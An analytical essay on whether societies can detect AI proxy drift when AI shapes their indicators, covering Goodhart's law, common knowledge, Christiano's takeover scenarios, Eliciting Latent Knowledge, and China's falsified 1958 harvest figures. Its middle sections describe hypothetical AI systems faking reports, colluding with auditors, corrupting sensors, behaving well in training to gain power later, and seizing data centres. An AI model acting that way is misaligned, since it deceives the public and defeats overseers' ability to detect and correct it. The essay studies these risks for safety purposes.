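# Whether societies can detect AI proxy drift when AI shapes their own indicators

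## Proxy drift, indicators and shared knowledge

AI proxy drift is the growing gap between the measure an AI system pursues and the outcome people wanted that measure to represent. Societies learn about such gaps mainly from official statistics, opinion polls, audits and news. AI systems now help produce, answer and relay many of these, so the figures might stay good while the conditions they are meant to track get worse. Whether people would find out depends partly on how measures fail when they are used as targets, which economists have studied since the 1970s. It also depends on how groups come to know something together, which philosophers and political scientists have studied for about as long.

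### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of the outcome people care about. Neth's forthcoming philosophy paper, *Against Proxy Optimization*, lists familiar examples such as test scores for education, step counts for health, and gross domestic product for welfare. People have good reason to use proxies, since the outcomes are often too complicated to measure.

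Suppose a school's funding depends on its pupils' test scores. At first the pressure makes teachers prepare more carefully, and pupils learn more and score higher. After a while, the easiest way to raise scores is to drill old exam papers and drop whatever the test leaves out. Scores keep rising while learning stalls or falls. Proxy drift is this growing gap between a proxy (here, test scores) and the outcome it stood for (learning) as people or AI systems optimize the proxy.

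Neth illustrates the pattern with a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. Suppose the world has two good features, happiness x and beauty y, and its true value is x + y. Resources are finite, so only states with 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 are feasible, and neither feature can fall below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so the optimizer maximizes x alone. It starts at x = 3 and y = 3, where true value is 6. It can raise x to about 3.6 without lowering y, which increases true value to about 6.6. Raising x further requires lowering y, and the optimizer finishes at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where true value is about 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved more generally that when every feature uses up resources, maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level.

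Drift does not necessarily leave anyone worse off. In Neth's example, if the optimizer starts at x = 2 and y = 2, true value rises from 4 to 4.25. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak case, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong case, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against assuming that every proxy becomes harmful, and concludes that a proxy needs to be tested under the same optimization pressure it will face in use. A good correlation in data from before anyone was optimizing is limited evidence that the proxy will track the goal under that pressure.

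The general name for these failures is Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, in writing about monetary policy, that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

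*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the law covers. In the regressional variant, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it, so a school that admits the top scorers on one test admits some who had a lucky day. In the extremal variant, selection pushes the proxy to values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds, much as a wind gauge reads too low in a storm stronger than it was designed for. In the causal variant, the person relying on the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher simply changes the grades. In the adversarial variant, someone with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the possibly legendary story of colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

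The regressional variant is unavoidable. If the noise in a test varies as much as the ability it measures, and both follow a bell curve, pupils who score 20 points above average are typically only 10 points above average in ability. The adversarial variant probably matters most for public statistics. Manheim and Garrabrant link it to Campbell's law, which holds that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more corruption it attracts. They add that Goodhart effects grow with the effort put into optimizing the proxy, and that AI increases the effort available.

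In AI training the proxy is often a reward model, a learned scorer that stands in for human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical causal case. Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model may learn to reward length, and training would then produce longer answers that are no better.

### Detection, shared knowledge and correction

Reversing proxy drift in a society usually takes three steps, which discussions often treat as one. First, someone detects the gap between the indicator and what it is meant to measure, as when a teacher notices that pupils with top marks cannot write a paragraph. Next, parents, teachers and officials come to share that knowledge. Then someone with the power to correct the gap does so, perhaps by changing the funding rule. The first two steps can each happen without the next. A statistician may find the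 gap and tell nobody, or a whole country may know that a figure is worthless but be unable to change the conditions behind it. The second step is not always necessary, since a head teacher who notices pupils being drilled for tests and controls the timetable can stop it alone.

Shared knowledge is knowledge that people hold and know that others hold too, so that they can act on it together. Philosophers have a stricter notion, common knowledge, and the middle step is hard because common knowledge differs from merely mutual knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class whose instructor will be late. Every student knows this, which makes it mutual knowledge, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Then one student says it aloud. The class learns nothing new about the instructor, but now everyone knows that everyone knows,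 everyone knows that everyone knows that, and so on without end.

No one can think through an endless series, but the philosopher David Lewis, who gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in 1969, found a finite set of conditions that generates the series. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows that some public event happened, anyone who knows this also knows that everyone else knows it, and everyone can infer the fact from the event. The members must also know that they reason alike from the same background. The remark in the classroom is such an event, and so is an unemployment rate read out on the evening news.

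Lewis later regretted the word "knowledge", because the conditions don't guarantee that what the group comes to believe is true. This matters for indicators because a false figure on the evening news gives people both a false belief and the belief that everyone else shares it.

The political scientist Michael Chwe applies the idea to collective action in *Elevating Common Knowledge* (2015). If each person will join a march only if a million others do, everyone staying at home and everyone marching are both stable outcomes. A widespread wish to march is not enough to move people from staying at home to marching, because they also need to know that others share the wish.

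A four-person model from *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (Chwe 1999) makes the point precisely. In the paper, the four are deciding whether to revolt, but suppose instead that they are parents at the school. Each will sign a public complaint only if she is certain that at least three of the four, including herself, will sign. They learn whether others are ready to sign only by talking, and they talk in a square: Ann with Beth, Beth with Carla, Carla with Dina, and Dina with Ann.

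Ann therefore knows that she, Beth and Dina would each sign if two others did. All four parents know of enough willing signers, yet nobody signs. Ann has not spoken with Carla, so she cannot rule out that Carla would never sign anything. In that case Beth, who has spoken only with Ann and Carla, could not be sure of a third signature and would not sign. So Ann cannot count on Beth or, for the same reason, on Dina. The other three parents face the same problem.

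In a second arrangement of the four conversations, Ann, Beth and Carla all talk with one another and Dina talks only with Carla. Under Chwe's assumption that people settle on the outcome with the most participation, Ann, Beth and Carla sign and Dina stays out. Ann knows the minds of exactly two other parents in both arrangements, but in the second she also knows what those two know about each other.

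Some field evidence suggests that publicity has this effect outside models. Chwe reports a study by Eric Arias in San Bartolomé Quialana, a rural community in Oaxaca, Mexico, that used an audio soap opera opposing violence against women. People who heard it on a CD player at home showed no significant change in attitude. Attitudes did change when people heard it over the village loudspeaker or in community meetings. The result fits Chwe's account, but it comes from only one community, and meetings also give people a chance to talk, so it doesn't rule out every other explanation.

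### Where AI enters an indicator

An indicator is a published measurement or report that a society uses to judge how things are going. Writers on AI also call it a feedback signal. Because it is published, it can serve as the public event in Lewis's conditions. Each indicator is produced through a measurement channel, which is the whole path from an event in the world to the published figure or report, including whoever collects, processes and relays the information. AI can enter that path at four points.

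1. The measured party uses AI to look good. A firm facing an inspection can have a language model write its records in the form that inspectors score highly.
2. AI answers in place of people. A synthetic respondent is an AI agent that answers a survey while passing for a human participant. A simulated respondent is a persona that a language model plays at the pollster's own request, in place of a human interview. The pollster knows about the substitution only in the simulated case.
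3. The measuring body uses AI to compute the figure, for instance to classify records, fill in missing answers or read satellite images.
4. AI relays the figure to the public, by choosing which reports people see or by summarising them.

None of this is bad for measurement as such. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which treats these faults as failures of sensing in a control loop, also lists detectors for illegal logging and tumours among the tasks that AI improved. The worry is about AI-optimized indicators, which are those whose value people train, select or instruct AI systems to improve, or that AI systems shape while pursuing some other target. A logging detector trained for accuracy does not raise this worry, because its training does not reward a low count of felled trees. A news feed tuned for clicks does, because it can shape what readers believe about the economy even if nobody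 involved cares about those beliefs.

### The pessimistic argument

These pieces combine into an argument that societies will fail to correct AI proxy drift. It has five premises.

1. Correcting drift across a society needs shared knowledge that outcomes are getting worse.
2. In a large society, that shared knowledge comes from indicators.
3. AI systems shape the indicators.
4. Their influence pushes the indicators towards good news.
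5. No independent channel remains that would show the bad news.

If all five hold, people never come to know together that things are getting worse, and the drift continues.

The opening premise rests on Chwe's work. *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* (Chwe, 1998) argues that solving coordination problems requires common knowledge, though the abstract of an earlier working paper by Chwe is more guarded and calls it sufficient and only "in some sense necessary" for collective action. The premise concerns drift that no single actor can correct, unlike the head teacher's timetable. Societies rely on indicators because nobody sees more than a small part of a national economy in person. The argument allows that people who lose their jobs or savings know it directly, but it treats what they know as private knowledge, which leaves each of them roughly where Ann was in the square.

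The claim that AI shapes indicators concerns the four entry points, and it will hold more for some indicators than for others. The premise about good news is a stronger claim because it specifies a direction. Errors on both sides of the truth make an indicator noisy, but a long enough series will still show a decline. To hide the decline, the indicator has to err in one direction. One source of this bias is self-interest, since schools, firms and governments all prefer to look good. Another is training on human approval, which can create the bias without any developer intending it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a possible loop in which tired overseers approve whatever reads fluently, developers count the approvals as success, and the systems learn to produce confident, oversimplified summaries that discourage scrutiny.

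The last premise depends on what counts as an independent channel, which here means a measurement channel whose errors do not come from the same source as those of the indicator it checks. When channels share a source of error, their errors are correlated, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) gives the example of AI agents in different public offices that arrive at the same negative risk profile of a person. It says their consensus reflects "convergent optimization rather than independent corroboration". *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether there is still an AI-free human baseline to sample. If language models already influence people's own answers and decisions, interviewing people in person removes less of the shared error than it seems to.

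The argument concerns AI systems that only pursue a proxy, and does not assume influence-seeking systems, which try to gain or keep power. This distinction goes back to *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The first part of the essay concerns machine learning that makes people better at getting "what we can measure", and influence-seeking enters only in the second. In a reply to readers under the essay, Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2019) wrote that if specifying goals were the only problem, developers could probably build systems that really do avoid killing people, and that the evidence humans look at would still seem fine after things had gone badly wrong.

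*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) presents a formal model with a related result. In the model, people pass on what AI systems tell them, and developers retrain the systems on the resulting conversation. If this loop is strong enough, small errors grow until collective knowledge deteriorates, even though no one is malicious or irrational. The model shows that such a collapse is possible under its assumptions, but not whether any real society is close to the threshold.

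## Christiano's scenario of an automated economy with only good reports

Paul Christiano has twice turned the pessimistic argument into a story. His 2019 essay sketches how measurable goals could take over a society's institutions. A longer story from 2021 follows one such society through several rounds of repair. Its fairly competent people notice and punish frauds, add sensors and audit their auditors, but their indicators still end up showing only good news. Each repair is an attempt to build an independent channel, so the story mostly bears on the argument's last premise, that no such channel remains.

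### Goals that are easy to measure

Anyone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep whichever works, because the result shows up quickly. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, since no quick result shows which advice was good. Christiano also notes that reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime, and that increasing wealth on paper is easier than increasing real control over resources. Institutions already lean towards the measurable goals. Machine learning widens the gap between these and harder-to-measure goals because it can test a huge number of strategies against any goal people can score.

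In the essay, automated law enforcement at first reduces complaints and makes people feel safer. Eventually it gets the same results by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. For a while people notice such problems, choose better proxies and ban the worst abuses. But as the system becomes more complex, improving the proxies becomes too hard for human reasoning. People then leave that job to trial and error as well, which also pursues a measurable target.

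In Christiano's scenario, many people have a vague sense that something has gone wrong. There may be popular movements for reform, though he expects them to be poorly directed. Intellectual elites are uncertain for good reasons, because people really are getting richer for a while and the early signs look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. There may never be a moment when "consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". A state that slows its AI down on its own falls behind economically and militarily.

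In Ben Pace's starker 2020 summary of Christiano's essay, economic output, crime figures, life satisfaction and approval of Congress all look excellent while crime continues and people's lives are miserable. Pace warned that he had probably made the most errors where he added concrete detail, and this looks like one of those errors, because some of the good news in the original is true. That partial truth arguably makes the drift harder to expose, because someone who confirms that incomes have risen may then trust the crime figures too.

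Sam Clarke, in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, found it unclear why people in the first part of Christiano's essay could not reverse course in time. No AI system directly causes human extinction in that part, so the danger depends on people getting stuck in a bad situation. The 2021 story gives one possible reason they might.

### The repairs and how they fail

The story opens with AI systems running factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. Other AI systems invest money using complicated forecasts and AI-generated audits. At first people can follow what is going on, but soon they cannot judge a factory design by looking at it, because they don't know what the robots are doing or why one design beats another. They cannot judge an investment argument either, since it rests on strange claims about the economy six months ahead. So they judge by results. Amazon pays its shareholders,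 consumers like the products, American cities survive the war games, and the numbers in people's accounts go up.

Some of these results turn out to be fake. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out when trying to withdraw it. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent fourth-quarter results without the revenue to support them. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city while corrupting its outgoing communications so that everything there looks fine. Such incidents are plausible, since human auditors in Gujarat reported false pollution readings for the factories that paid them, and AI systems already cheat on tests of their abilities.

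People in the story respond with delayed penalties. If an audit is later corrected, the developers train on the corrected figures and add a large penalty. If an investment proves fraudulent, they count it as a heavy loss in the adviser's training. This works well at first because there is plenty of data about fraud and people understand the economy well enough for most frauds to surface. The systems learn that this quarter's figures are only one clue to their goal, which also requires that nothing look suspicious next year.

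The weakness is that a penalty depends on discovery. Christiano gives no numbers, but suppose a system gains 10 points for a false report and loses 40 if the report is discovered. If investigators discover half of all false reports, a false report loses 10 points on average, and training discourages it. If they discover only one in twenty of a better-hidden kind, each report of that kind gains 8 points on average. Training on discovered fraud therefore removes the frauds that people tend to find. A fraud that nobody ever finds earns as much as honest work with the same reported results. Few frauds are that well hidden while people understand the economy, but more are as the economy becomes harder to understand.

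People add more sensors to try to close the gap. They audit the auditors, put cameras in their offices and keep records of email traffic. If someone interferes with the link to one camera, a hundred others can record it. AI systems predict what huge numbers of sensors will show, so that any oddity stands out. Cheating now requires fooling many channels at once and keeping their records consistent with each other.

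This protection depends on the channels failing separately. Suppose an intruder has a one in ten chance of corrupting any given camera. With three independent cameras, the chance of corrupting all three is one in a thousand. If all the cameras send their pictures over a single network, and the intruder has a one in ten chance of corrupting that network, the chance of corrupting them all is at least one in ten, no matter how many cameras there are. In the story, machines gradually build and install the sensors, and they also build the communications infrastructure that carries and records the data. The channels therefore become less independent even as their number grows, and people have no good way to detect this.

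People come to judge regulation, including the checks on AI, by its results, just as they judged the factories. Cheap drones could steal, kidnap and extort without anyone being able to trace them to a legal owner. Before that happens, governments adopt rules that make attacks traceable, which require many more cameras and elaborate bookkeeping. Owners then have to pay for any damage, and their AI systems learn to avoid causing it. Most people don't understand the rules or the accompanying treaties, but they know the arrangement works because nobody is dying. Governments also prefer safeguards that don't reduce competitiveness, and they rely on AI systems to identify them.

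Watchdogs last longer than most other protections because they offer reasons. For a time they can explain why an apparently minor charge is part of a larger danger, and their warnings lead to real changes. Later, people cannot tell true alarms from false ones. Some AI auditors report no problem, while those trained to be more sceptical always report one but cannot demonstrate it in a way people would understand.

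Suppose one factory in ten is dangerous. A watchdog that raises the alarm at 90% of dangerous factories and 10% of safe ones is very useful, because an alarm raises the chance of danger from 10% to 50%. A watchdog that always raises the alarm, or never does, leaves the chance at 10%. The society in the scenario has watchdogs of both these kinds, and together they give it no information about which factories are dangerous. Inspections don't help either, because investigators who take a factory apart find huge numbers of incomprehensible robots and components, and they can follow a part along the supply chain without learning what it is for.

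For much of this period people could still shut everything down. They don't, partly because a country that did so alone would expect to become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts of that outcome. Life is also pleasant in many ways, with beautiful new homes and excellent products. Many people are frightened and know that others are too, but this shared knowledge of danger supports no particular correction because people don't agree on what has gone wrong or where.

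In the end the systems for detecting problems fail, and no report shows it. Machines insert security flaws into sensors, or destroy the sensors too quickly for anyone to notice. They seize data centres and replace the training data with images of "optimal news". They stop or kill people who try to intervene. Experts who think about it are not surprised, because they never had a method for building better sensors. An AI system can help design a new sensor, but only by optimizing some metric that people can already measure. Going further requires people to think ahead about new problems, and by then human thought is far too slow.

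### When drift becomes tampering

For most of the story, the systems get good reports largely by keeping conditions good, since that is the most reliable way to get them. A system tampers when it instead changes a measurement channel so that the report no longer depends on the event. The teacher who changes grades in Manheim and Garrabrant's example does this on a small scale.

By this definition, tampering appears near the beginning, when the drones corrupt the communications out of the city. People catch it because the war game ends and someone checks who holds the city. At the end of the scenario, the tampering is on a larger scale and there is no later check. Christiano doesn't have to assume that the systems acquire a new motive in between, because a system trained to make things look good to people already has a reason to tamper whenever tampering is easier than improving conditions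 and nobody will find out.

Christiano had explained earlier why faking good reports might be easier. Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, quoted the older passage in the comments on the 2019 essay. In it, Christiano observes that there are far fewer constraints on what reaches a sensor than on what the world is like. Controlling the cameras may be enough to make a city look safe, whereas actual safety takes police, hospitals and sound buildings. Christiano adds that even an AI of roughly human ability could hide a plan to corrupt a sensor, for instance by working with an outside attacker who does it on the AI's behalf.

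Whether the last step needs influence-seeking depends on what the term covers. In the main version of the 2021 story, every system keeps trying to make things look good by something like the judgement of people with AI assistance. None seeks power for its own sake. They seize data centres and stop people from intervening because people with working sensors might record something that looks bad. The ending therefore needs systems that can make long-range plans and take power as a means, which makes them influence-seeking in practice even if they didn't start out seeking power.

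Christiano also describes two variants. In one, a system cares about the training score that some copy of itself receives, so it only has to seize the hardware on which that copy runs. In the other, a system has an unrelated goal and behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. This second system needn't corrupt any sensors, as long as nobody can take back the resources it controls. He thinks both variants would usually fail at a somewhat earlier stage and would be harder to fix by adding or hardening sensors, though he sees more technical solutions to them. Christiano wrote in the 2019 essay that there is no clean line between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that was never pursuing the proxy.

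A reader can therefore accept that bad conditions would go unseen but doubt that AI systems would take over permanently. Bad conditions will go unseen if AI systems pursue good reports in a world that people no longer understand. A permanent takeover also requires the systems to plan far ahead to protect those reports from correction.

The systems do not have to coordinate explicitly in either case. Christiano imagines them competing constantly, like the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King. But if many of them do better when people are deluded, he expects them to push toward delusion. This weakens the natural safeguard of having rival firms' AI systems check one another.

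*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, poses tampering as a technical question. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people can see the diamond only through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts the video that would follow from any plan. The video looks the same whether the diamond stays where it is or a thief takes it and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens. To forecast the video well, the predictor may need to keep track of the thief and the picture, and it would then have information that people lack.

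To get that information out, developers could train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases where people know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. One answers from the predictor's information, while the other gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match in every case that people can check, but differ when the video misleads everyone. The Center considered a series of training methods and, for each, described a possible case in which it might produce the second kind. If someone found a method that worked, people could learn of tampering without relying on the sensors.

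### How likely Christiano thinks it is

Christiano places the 2021 story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of three axes: compared with what he expects, the alignment problem is somewhat harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse. The axes are clearly not independent, since a harder technical problem makes a worse outcome more likely. If they were independent, a world at least this extreme on all three would have a probability between 0.1% and 0.8%. He gives no overall probability, so his figures show only that he considers the story fairly unusual.

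He especially doubts the competence. He thinks things would probably become a mess much earlier, with AI systems committing fraud everywhere, people shouting at each other and the means of correcting problems breaking down. People in such a world would easily see that things were going badly but would fail to correct them, so better indicators would help less.

Christiano guesses that the world will take roughly 3 to 30 years to go from being somewhat strange to changing extremely rapidly because of AI, and his story is set near the fast end of that range. He considers the scenario significantly less frightening if the transition is slower, mostly because people would have more time to solve the problems.

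Christiano's comments on the 2019 essay are more optimistic still. His median outcome was that people solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want, well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he expected them typically to avoid the crudest failures, such as compromised sensors, for a long time. Most plausible ways of corrupting a sensor involve intermediate steps, such as probing a network or contacting an accomplice. A weaker AI could notice signs of corruption at these steps and have the system penalised before it went further. He thought this defence would eventually break down, but quite late.

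This is the most hopeful technical claim in the debate. As the 2021 story helps to show, it depends on the weaker AI receiving the hints through a channel that the stronger system doesn't control. If the stronger system also maintains the logs that the weaker one reads, it can remove the hints.

### Objections and replies

Shulman doubted that a society could keep receiving good reports for long while the world deteriorated, as in Christiano's scenario. He argued that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it at once to build better-aligned AI and to undo damage such as manipulation by click-maximizing feeds. If they have lost the power to undo that damage, they will soon lose nearly everything else. He thought a patchwork was possible, in which AI systems take over some states while others, such as Japan, keep their AI under human control.

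Another commenter replied that somewhat aligned systems may aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment. The commenter argued that people can safely use the systems' solutions if they can check them, but that in that case supervision was not the hard part. Christiano conceded much of the point about duration. He said the period might seem very brief to an onlooker, and guessed that it might precede an open takeover by something like a year. He focused on it because he thought it contained the last chances to avert disaster.

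A short window would make drift hard to detect with official indicators, even if Shulman is right that the condition is unstable. An annual survey would produce one or two readings in that time, and statisticians rarely identify a trend from two. Quarterly figures would provide perhaps four or five, and agencies often revise those later.

Another reason for doubt is that people often apply a new method too widely, find out where it stops working and pull back, usually without much harm. On this view there is little reason to expect AI to be different. For example, in the late 1940s George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for finding the best solution to a large class of planning problems. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer recommended. Its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar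 from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he settled for a common-sense diet.

But Dantzig's computer only gave advice, and anyone could see that the advice was absurd. A deployed AI system acts on the world before people have judged its plan, and its mistakes can be subtle. One reply to the objection adds that Christiano's scenario applies only once AI is responsible for perhaps more than 90% of the economy, and that nothing in the history of computing resembles this. That condition answers the analogy, but it also makes the scenario hard to test beforehand. At the end of the 2010s, sceptics said they saw no sign of it. Defenders of the scenario pointed to social media feeds, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell has accused of changing users to make their clicks more predictable, though people dispute how far the feeds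 still work that way.

The same sceptics asked why measurability should be the limit that matters, since machine learning at that time was also weak at tasks with little data. A national economy yields at most a few hundred readings of its output, far too few to train a large model, so AI might just as well have advanced microeconomics but not macroeconomics. The usual answer is that better methods will gradually remove the other limits, but a system with no good measure of what people want may still lack one even with all the data and computing power it could use. That seems right to me, though it assumes that AI systems won't simply learn what people mean.

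In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that Christiano's fear does not fit what economists know about agents, people paid to act for others. Agents can earn extra income, called agency rents, when their employers cannot see everything they know and do. Hanson finds it plausible that employers' losses to these rents grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If AI lets people do twice as much, they would lose about twice as much to their agents and still be much better off. Economic models predict modest losses even though they usually assume perfectly rational agents. Hanson also doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers would be worse off if the available advisers were more capable.

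Christiano said he did not think his scenario implied extremely high agency rents. He thought AI would probably make people richer in absolute terms, but he was concerned that their share of influence over the future could shrink while their incomes grew. This narrows his disagreement with Hanson, whose essay also partly supports him. Hanson lists several things that make agents harder to manage, including actions hidden from both employers and other agents, noisy information about outcomes, and easy coordination between agents. By the middle of the 2021 story, hidden actions and noisy information are both common. So intelligence may not be dangerous by itself, as long as someone other than the agents can report the actual outcomes.

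After the 2021 story, one reader asked Christiano why no AI inspector would expose a plot to seize the world's cameras, since with so many systems competing, an inspector that did so ought to earn an enormous reward. Christiano agreed that this would work if the inspector could demonstrate the plot in terms people understood. Competition would hardly matter in that case, because people would train some systems specifically to explain risks to them. The story therefore requires a plot that doesn't look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every catch. It might depend on tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or on interactions between computer systems that nobody can feasibly simulate. He called this one of the big ways in which the story is more pessimistic than his default view.

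An inspector that cannot explain itself might still earn trust through a record of correct warnings. But its warnings can only be checked against events, and the society in the story has become very good at preventing visible trouble. Christiano noticed in 2019 that people who stop small failures early may similarly get no medium-sized warnings. Officials could supply some of the missing events by deliberately hiding a known fault in one factory in a hundred and seeing which inspectors found it. This would measure how well inspectors find the faults people know how to plant, but not how well they find others.

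The remaining objection is that AI also improves human reasoning. A commenter on the 2019 essay expected even the problem in its first part to be solved by default for this reason, since the essay seems to assume that human reasoning stays at its present strength while everything else advances. In the 2021 story, people are better educated than ever and have powerful AI tutors, but Christiano assumes that their understanding still grows very slowly compared with the automated economy. Whether the objection succeeds depends mainly on that difference in speed. In his replies, Christiano said he expects people to have much more time, and to make much more progress, than they do in the story.

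Better reasoning also requires trustworthy AI tutors and filters. Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, asked what would stop rival groups from driving everyone mad with AI-powered propaganda. Christiano answered that automated systems would screen most messages before a person read them. If an attacker can predict that a message will manipulate someone, a defender of similar ability can predict it too and warn the reader. Senders might also have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability. Dai objected that an AI might cultivate a person over years of ordinary conversation, and he couldn't see how a filter would distinguish that from a friend with strong opinions. Christiano compared the problem to computer security. He thought it might prove too hard for civilization to cope with, though he didn't think it looked especially hard in principle.

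### Institutions that check one another

Much of the 2021 story is about technical sensors, but societies also rely on institutions to check one another. Statistical offices check companies' claims, newspapers check governments, and voters can remove officials who let these checks fail. Christiano called Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* similar to his own story in many ways. It describes worlds where humanity dies out because of AI technology, although no single person, company or machine is the cause. An investigator in such a world may find that every part of the system is doing roughly what its owner asked.

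In a related argument, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) holds that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they depended on human participation. Firms needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needed people to make it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, all three need people less and are under less pressure to treat them well. Voting and consumer choice remain, but they lose some of the force that human labour gave them.

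The economy, the state and culture also affect one another. People usually use one to correct another, as when voters use the state to restrain companies. But companies that make profits with few workers can spend some of that money on lobbying and media, which changes laws and what people regard as normal. Misalignment in the economy can then spread to the state and culture that were supposed to correct it. If this is right, indicators from separate institutions may share more error than they appear to. A ministry publishes employment figures and a newspaper reports on them, but both may depend on the same few companies for money, data and software. The paper argues from incentives and doesn't measure how quickly any of this happens, and some institutions may be much better insulated than others.

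*Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats failed sensing as one of several ways to lose control. A house can freeze because its thermostat's thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, even though the boiler works and the owner chose the right setting. It can also freeze because the boiler is broken, and then an accurate thermometer won't help. In Christiano's story, people fail to act on a problem they can see, and only later lose the ability to see it. For years they know that they no longer understand their economy, and they could still shut the factories down. They don't because they fear falling behind a rival country, and a better sensor would not have removed that fear.

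## Falsified official figures: China's grain harvest and Argentina's inflation

The governments of China and Argentina both published badly false figures without AI, and the process of detecting and correcting them failed at a different step in each country. During China's Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for very fast economic growth that began in 1958, officials reported record harvests while millions of people starved. Villagers knew they were hungry, but this did not become shared knowledge that the country could act on. Argentina's government published inflation rates far below the real ones from 2007 to 2015, even though economists and newspapers openly said the figures were false.

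### How the harvest grew on paper

The exaggeration began as a contest among local officials to report the highest yields. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) reports that on 8 June 1958 officials of a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes per hectare. Officials elsewhere claimed higher yields within days, and by late September those in Qinghai were claiming 64 tonnes. The highest claim for rice, made in Guangdong, was about 450 tonnes per hectare. China's average yield for all grain that year was about 1.6 tonnes per hectare.

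Officials had good reason to join in. Early in 1958 Mao had made two senior colleagues, Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, confess to being too cautious about growth. Several provincial leaders who shared their doubts lost their posts, and Mao promoted enthusiasts. Reporting an ordinary harvest now looked disloyal. All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures overstated their 1958 output. Together they reported about 417 million tonnes but had harvested about 186 million.

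Leaders in Beijing discounted the harvest figures they received, but not by enough. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for local exaggeration and still estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes. He guaranteed 375 million in the worst case. A later recalculation put the national harvest at 200 million.

Such an allowance is difficult to make, partly because the provinces exaggerated by very different amounts. Jilin overstated its harvest by 13% and Shandong by 308%. If Tan had halved every report, he would have credited Jilin with 3 million tonnes when it had harvested 5.3 million, and Shandong with 25 million when it had harvested 12.3 million. Nobody could recover the true harvests from the reports without knowing how much each province had exaggerated.

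The public figures followed the same course. *Communes and the Agricultural Crisis in Communist China* (Jones and Poleman, 1962) records that the government first announced a 1958 harvest of 375 million tonnes, about double the year before, and later cut this to 250 million. For 1959 it claimed 270 million. The revised 1958 figure was still too high, but it was low enough to make the 1959 figure look like growth. In fact, the 1959 harvest was about 15% smaller than that of 1958.

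Jones and Poleman worked from outside China, largely by reading the Communist Party's own press closely. Their estimates of 210 million tonnes for 1958 and 192 million for 1959 were much closer to the truth than the official figures. Their estimate of 185 million for 1960 was less accurate, as the declines that Fan and colleagues report imply less than 145 million. Outsiders could tell that the official figures were false, but even in 1962 Jones and Poleman did not realize how far output had fallen.

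### From reports to procurement

The state was the only legal buyer of grain. After each harvest it took a quota from the communes, which it used to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and build up reserves. Because of the inflated reports, the planners believed they had more grain than they could use, so they moved farm workers into industry and cut the area sown with grain from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Output fell that year, but the state raised its procurement by at least 10%, and grain exports reached their highest level of the 1950s and 1960s.

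Fan and colleagues estimate that the famine killed about 4 million people in 1959 and 10 million in 1960. Estimates of the total death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015).

Meng and colleagues think false reports alone were not enough to cause the famine. They calculate that after procurement the countryside kept enough of the 1959 harvest to give each rural person an average of 2,329 calories a day, when roughly 800 were needed to stay alive. But the food was badly distributed between places. Death rates during the famine were higher in the provinces that grew more food per head, which was not the case in other years. Even an accurate national average would therefore not have revealed the famine.

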